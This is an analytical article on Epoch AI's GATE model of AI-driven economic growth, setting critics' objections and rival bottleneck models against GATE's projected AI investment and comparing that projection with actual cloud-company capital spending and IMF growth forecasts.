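Greenblatt thinks GATE's growth is too slow. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that GATE's assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people at research. Such AI might also speed up the building of chip factories, or find a way to do without them. The website offers a scenario built from 95th-percentile parameter values, and Greenblatt found even that much less aggressive than his median expectation.

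In a "software intelligence explosion", AI would improve its own algorithms so quickly that it would need neither many more chips nor a booming economy. Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE can produce software progress on that scale only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year.

Greenblatt is right that GATE leaves out a feedback that could speed everything up, but the strength of that feedback is unknown and depends on what else AI research needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several possible limits on it. AI companies use much of their compute for experiments, so if research depends heavily on experiments, even cleverer AI researchers will be limited by the supply of chips. A shortage of good data or of compute for running the AI researchers could also limit progress.

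Fradkin also criticized GATE for holding all other technology constant, even though AI could, for example, help a warehouse run its heating better. Epoch AI says it left out wider technological progress partly because, for many parameter values, consumption would grow without limit and GATE's method for finding the best plan would be hard to apply.

### Models in which bottlenecks slow growth more

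Jones and Tonetti include much of what Greenblatt and Fradkin found missing. In their model, automation speeds up the search for new ideas as well as the production of goods, but growth still accelerates slowly. If AI continues the pattern of US automation since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060.

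In both models, slow progress on some tasks limits the gains from progress on others. The models differ mainly in how quickly machines get better at a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti find in US data that machines have improved faster than people by at least 3 percentage points a year. At GATE's starting rates of hardware and software progress, the number of digital workers a dollar can buy would more than double every year.

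Neither rate is a safe guide to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's history covers machines that could not learn new tasks on their own. They identified which tasks industries had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic". GATE's rate comes from chips and algorithms, so it applies to jobs like plumbing only if digital workers can do physical work.

Other writers disagree about how much bottlenecks will slow growth. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the tasks that hold back the rest, which delays the large gains. Bayesian Investor replies in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that automation will come sooner than Jones considers, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. A survey of research in *Bridging Distant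 Ideas* (2026) describes another 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, but only if automation advances fast enough.

### How Epoch AI interprets the results

Epoch AI presents GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, which show what would follow if the assumptions were true, rather than as its own predictions. It recommends the model for studying general patterns and considers the exact numbers much less reliable. The patterns Potlogea and Ho take from it are that growth could accelerate well before full automation and that the world may be investing too little in AI. They advise only moderate confidence. They think the simulations make it hard to defend near-certainty either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

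This reading suits the growth result better than the investment result, because faster growth before full automation is a general pattern that holds under a wide range of settings, while investment above 10% of GWP is a specific number. Epoch also warns that GATE probably predicts poorly near and after full automation, yet the planner invests largely for the sake of those later stages. In Potlogea and Ho's test, initial investment fell by more than a third, and most of that drop came from assuming an even chance that AI would never get beyond 30% of tasks.

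## How the projection compares with actual spending on AI

The world will invest about $1 trillion in AI in 2026, or 0.9% of GWP, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). That is five times GATE's starting level of $200 billion a year, though part of the difference arises because Goldman counts AI investment more broadly. The 0.9% share is still less than a tenth of GATE's 10% level. GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion in 2025, and the largest American cloud companies spent about a fiftieth of that on all their capital projects that year.

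### What the published figures include

Most published figures add up the capital spending of a few cloud companies. Such totals leave out everyone else and include projects that have little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs' researchers tried to correct for both problems by counting the large cloud companies' spending above its 2022 level as AI investment, then adding spending by other listed companies, important private ones and AI-related firms outside the United States. Two cross-checks, one using company profits and the other using government and trade data, gave similar totals.

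For the narrower counts, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives the 2025 spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up what the same companies expect to spend in 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* includes Oracle and counts new finance leases, which work much like purchases on credit. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that also covers four Chinese companies. The percentages below are shares of a GWP of $110 trillion.

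| Source | What the figure includes | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Fitzgerald | All capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $359 billion (0.3%) | $720 to $740 billion (0.7%) | About $1 trillion (0.9%) |
| Epoch AI | The same four and Oracle, with finance leases | Nearly $500 billion (0.4%) | $770 billion if the trend continues (0.7%) | No figure |
| Telecompaper | Those five and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | About $465 billion (0.4%) | $957 billion (0.9%) | Over $1.5 trillion (1.4%) |
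| Goldman Sachs | AI investment by companies worldwide | No figure | $1 trillion (0.9%) | 1.3% of GWP |

The $1 trillion for 2027 in the first row is Fitzgerald's guess. The companies have said only that spending will "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more". Chips are a large part of all these totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts chip purchases at tens of billions of dollars a quarter, excluding networking and buildings.

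These totals mostly leave out research. Adding GATE's starting assumption of $105 billion a year for research would bring the 2026 total to about 1% of GWP.

Shares of US GDP vary more because some divide worldwide spending by American output. Epoch AI did this when it described AI capital spending as about 3% of US GDP. Goldman Sachs counts only the $581 billion that companies are investing inside the United States, which is 1.8% of US GDP. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimated 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. That figure covers data center construction, networking equipment, and only the spending on computers that exceeds the trend from 2015 to 2022. Spending rose quickly after the first quarter, so a figure for the whole year would be higher.

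### How long growth would take to reach 10%

Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending had grown 70% a year since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. If all AI investment grew 70% a year from 0.9% of GWP in 2026, and GWP grew 5% a year in dollars, AI investment would pass 1% of GWP in 2027 and 5% in 2030, and reach 10% in 2031. If AI investment instead doubled every year, as the four largest companies' spending did between 2025 and 2026, it would pass 5% in 2029 and 10% in 2030.

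The extrapolation is weak because growth has been uneven. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending falling slightly in 2023, then rising 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. Analysts expect it to level off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, which would keep it well below 5% of GWP. But forecasts for this industry have tended to be too low. In January 2026 the four largest companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised that figure by at least $80 billion. Goldman Sachs strategists think the consensus for 2027 is also too low.

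Investing 10% of world output in AI would have little precedent. According to Goldman Sachs, investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the peak of the American telecom boom at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, just before it collapsed, and the peak of the housing boom at 6.6% in 2005. GATE's planner invests a much larger share than any of these, across the whole world at once.

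### Where the money would come from

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for most of their AI spending from their own profits. But their combined free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. In March, S&P Global (2026) noted that capital spending was outpacing revenue and pushing cloud companies toward debt. Google alone has $924 billion in future purchase commitments, so it could not cut back quickly if demand were weaker than expected.

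Further growth at 70% a year would therefore need much more borrowing, much more revenue, or both. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October about the growing risks from debt, including borrowing for AI, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). If AI's profits fall short of expectations, investment could slow sharply, share prices could fall and lenders could become more cautious. Companies could then lose funding they had come to depend on.

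Revenue has been growing very fast, however. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though Epoch AI thinks that pace is almost certainly unsustainable. In an August 2026 case study of the company, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growing frontier compute. The case study is good evidence about the next year or two at a leading developer, but $11 trillion a year is about 15 times what the four largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. No group of technology companies could raise that much without drawing on a large part of the world's savings.

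### Growth in 2027

The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.4% in 2027, the same rate as in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), while GATE's default run projects 23%. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the October outlook, describes the IMF's optimistic scenario for AI, in which companies build more AI infrastructure than expected and productivity gains are larger and come sooner. That scenario adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth and leaves world output 0.6% above the IMF's main forecast in 2029.

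The 23% projection will almost certainly be wrong, but that will be only weak evidence against GATE. The default run depends on tens of trillions of dollars of AI spending in 2025 and 2026, which never happened. With only the training runs that developers are known to have done, GATE's automated share would still be at its starting level, and the model would also project no growth from new automation. Ordinary growth in 2027 therefore would not show whether GATE is right about what automation adds to output.

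### Why investors spend less than the planner

Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation that early investment can differ greatly from today's because GATE is designed to calculate the best plan, not to match current behavior. The planner's $25 trillion is an estimate of what the world should have spent in 2025, if the model's assumptions hold.

Golub's review, published by Epoch AI, helps narrow down the possible reasons for the gap. In a competitive economy with markets for everything, including insurance against every risk, investors would choose the same plan as the planner, except they would spend too little on research whose benefits spill over to others. The gap must therefore come from those spillovers, from other ways real markets fall short of this ideal, or from mistakes in the model or in investors' expectations. Epoch AI chose a planner for *GATE* to avoid arbitrary assumptions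 about how AI companies compete, and left simulations of actual markets for later.

On Empiricrafting, Fradkin emphasized that investors capture little of the gain. Research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that society invests far too little in them, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the investors. The R&D wedge hardly reduces initial investment, but it covers only research. Data center owners also lose gains to their customers, so Fradkin's explanation could account for much more of the gap than the wedge's small effect suggests.

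Benzell pointed out that rival companies duplicate one another's work, while GATE's planner trains a single AI model for everyone. Benzell would divide the training compute by five, for the five leading labs, and thought this might delay progress by only a year. GATE's numbers support that guess, since a training run a fifth as large automates about 11 percentage points fewer tasks, or a little over a year's progress in the default run.

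A race can also push total spending too high. Benzell compared it to an auction in which every bidder pays and only one wins, and Golub noted that companies may overinvest early to secure a later monopoly. Races make the gap harder to explain, because actual spending would presumably be even lower without them. Fradkin guessed that the underinvestment effect is stronger.

Benzell objected mainly to how GATE determines the world's saving rate. In Benzell's view, the welfare formula does little except set that rate, and sets it unrealistically. People save for different reasons at different ages, and those who expect to be rich soon may save less now. Governments also change national saving when they run deficits. And if automation moves most income from workers to owners of capital, different people will decide how much to save. Benzell had advised Epoch to let users set a fixed saving rate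 instead.

The planner's spending would be very hard to sustain if the saving rate were fixed. Epoch's documentation gives world saving as about 27% of GWP, or $30 trillion a year. If $25 trillion of that went to AI, about $5 trillion would remain for all other equipment and buildings. Replacing what wears out takes about $29 trillion a year by GATE's values, so the stock of ordinary capital would shrink by more than 5% in a year. With AI investment at 10% of GWP, it would shrink by about 2% a year. These calculations are not Benzell's. The world could sustain AI investment at 10% of GWP for a while, but investing $25 trillion a year would require people to save far more than they do now.

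Potlogea and Ho add several more possible explanations. Investors may expect regulation to slow the use of AI, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. They may doubt that robots will soon be cheap enough for physical work, dislike bets with unknown odds, or follow one another. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho admit they can't identify the main cause, but they still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

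The gap between GATE's projection and actual spending doesn't alone show whether investors are spending too little or the model is wrong. If GATE's assumptions are right, investors are missing an enormous opportunity. If full automation needs far more compute than GATE assumes, or must wait for robots, the best level of investment is much lower and investors may be close to it. Actual spending in 2025 would be the same in both cases, so how people interpret the gap will depend on how much they already trust the model.

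Evidence on returns helps a little in assessing the projection. S&P Global reported in March that demand for AI computing still exceeded supply, and Epoch AI estimated in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Companies could probably have sold more computing power than they had built. But rental prices reflect what customers expect to gain from AI in the near term, while GATE's planner invests mainly for automation that comes later. The 2026 shortage is a reason to build more data centers, but it doesn't justify spending 25 times as much. It would be more informative to measure whether each tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do another 15% of tasks, as GATE assumes.

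Even if investors could profit by spending more on AI, the extra spending might not benefit society. Golub notes that AI companies don't pay for the harm their technology could do, such as loss of control over weapons, biological hazards or political instability. GATE's planner doesn't account for these harms either. Golub therefore thinks it isn't obvious that the world does too little AI research, and Potlogea and Ho agree that such harms count against their reading.

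### What GATE's developers expect, and the model's later history

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Potlogea and Ho cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, or under 0.2 percentage points a year. That is close to the effect in the IMF's optimistic scenario. Growth in GATE's default run exceeds 13%, the 2040 rate in Jones's fastest scenario, within two years of the run's start.

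GATE's developers don't expect anything so fast. Potlogea and Ho give no number of their own. They argue against near-certainty either way, by which they mean putting the chance that explosive growth is possible this century below 1% or above 99%. Fradkin said on the podcast that plenty of people at Epoch expect a takeoff over about 30 years, not two. Benzell replied that this was not the view of Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated the GATE project.

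Epoch AI planned to update GATE regularly and promised in the March 2025 announcement to publish a technical paper on the model's predictions soon. Potlogea and Ho's newsletter article that June discussed some of those predictions. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knew of, but said the model would need to be calibrated with real-world data and have its equations adjusted to produce realistic predictions. The same report described more than a fifth of world output going into AI even when investors are uncertain how much AI can automate. That is hard to reconcile with the 15% in Potlogea and Ho's test, unless the higher figure refers to a later year or a milder form of uncertainty.

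Epoch's plans for 2026 include a simpler interactive model that extends current trends in revenue and compute, but they do not mention GATE. Looking back about a year after GATE's release, an Epoch researcher wrote in an Epoch AI publication that the model had more than forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method. The researcher chose rebuilding GATE's web interface as a test of whether AI could do the researcher's own job. Epoch seems not to have released a revised version or the promised technical paper. In late November 2026, the documentation still listed a sensitivity analysis as future work.
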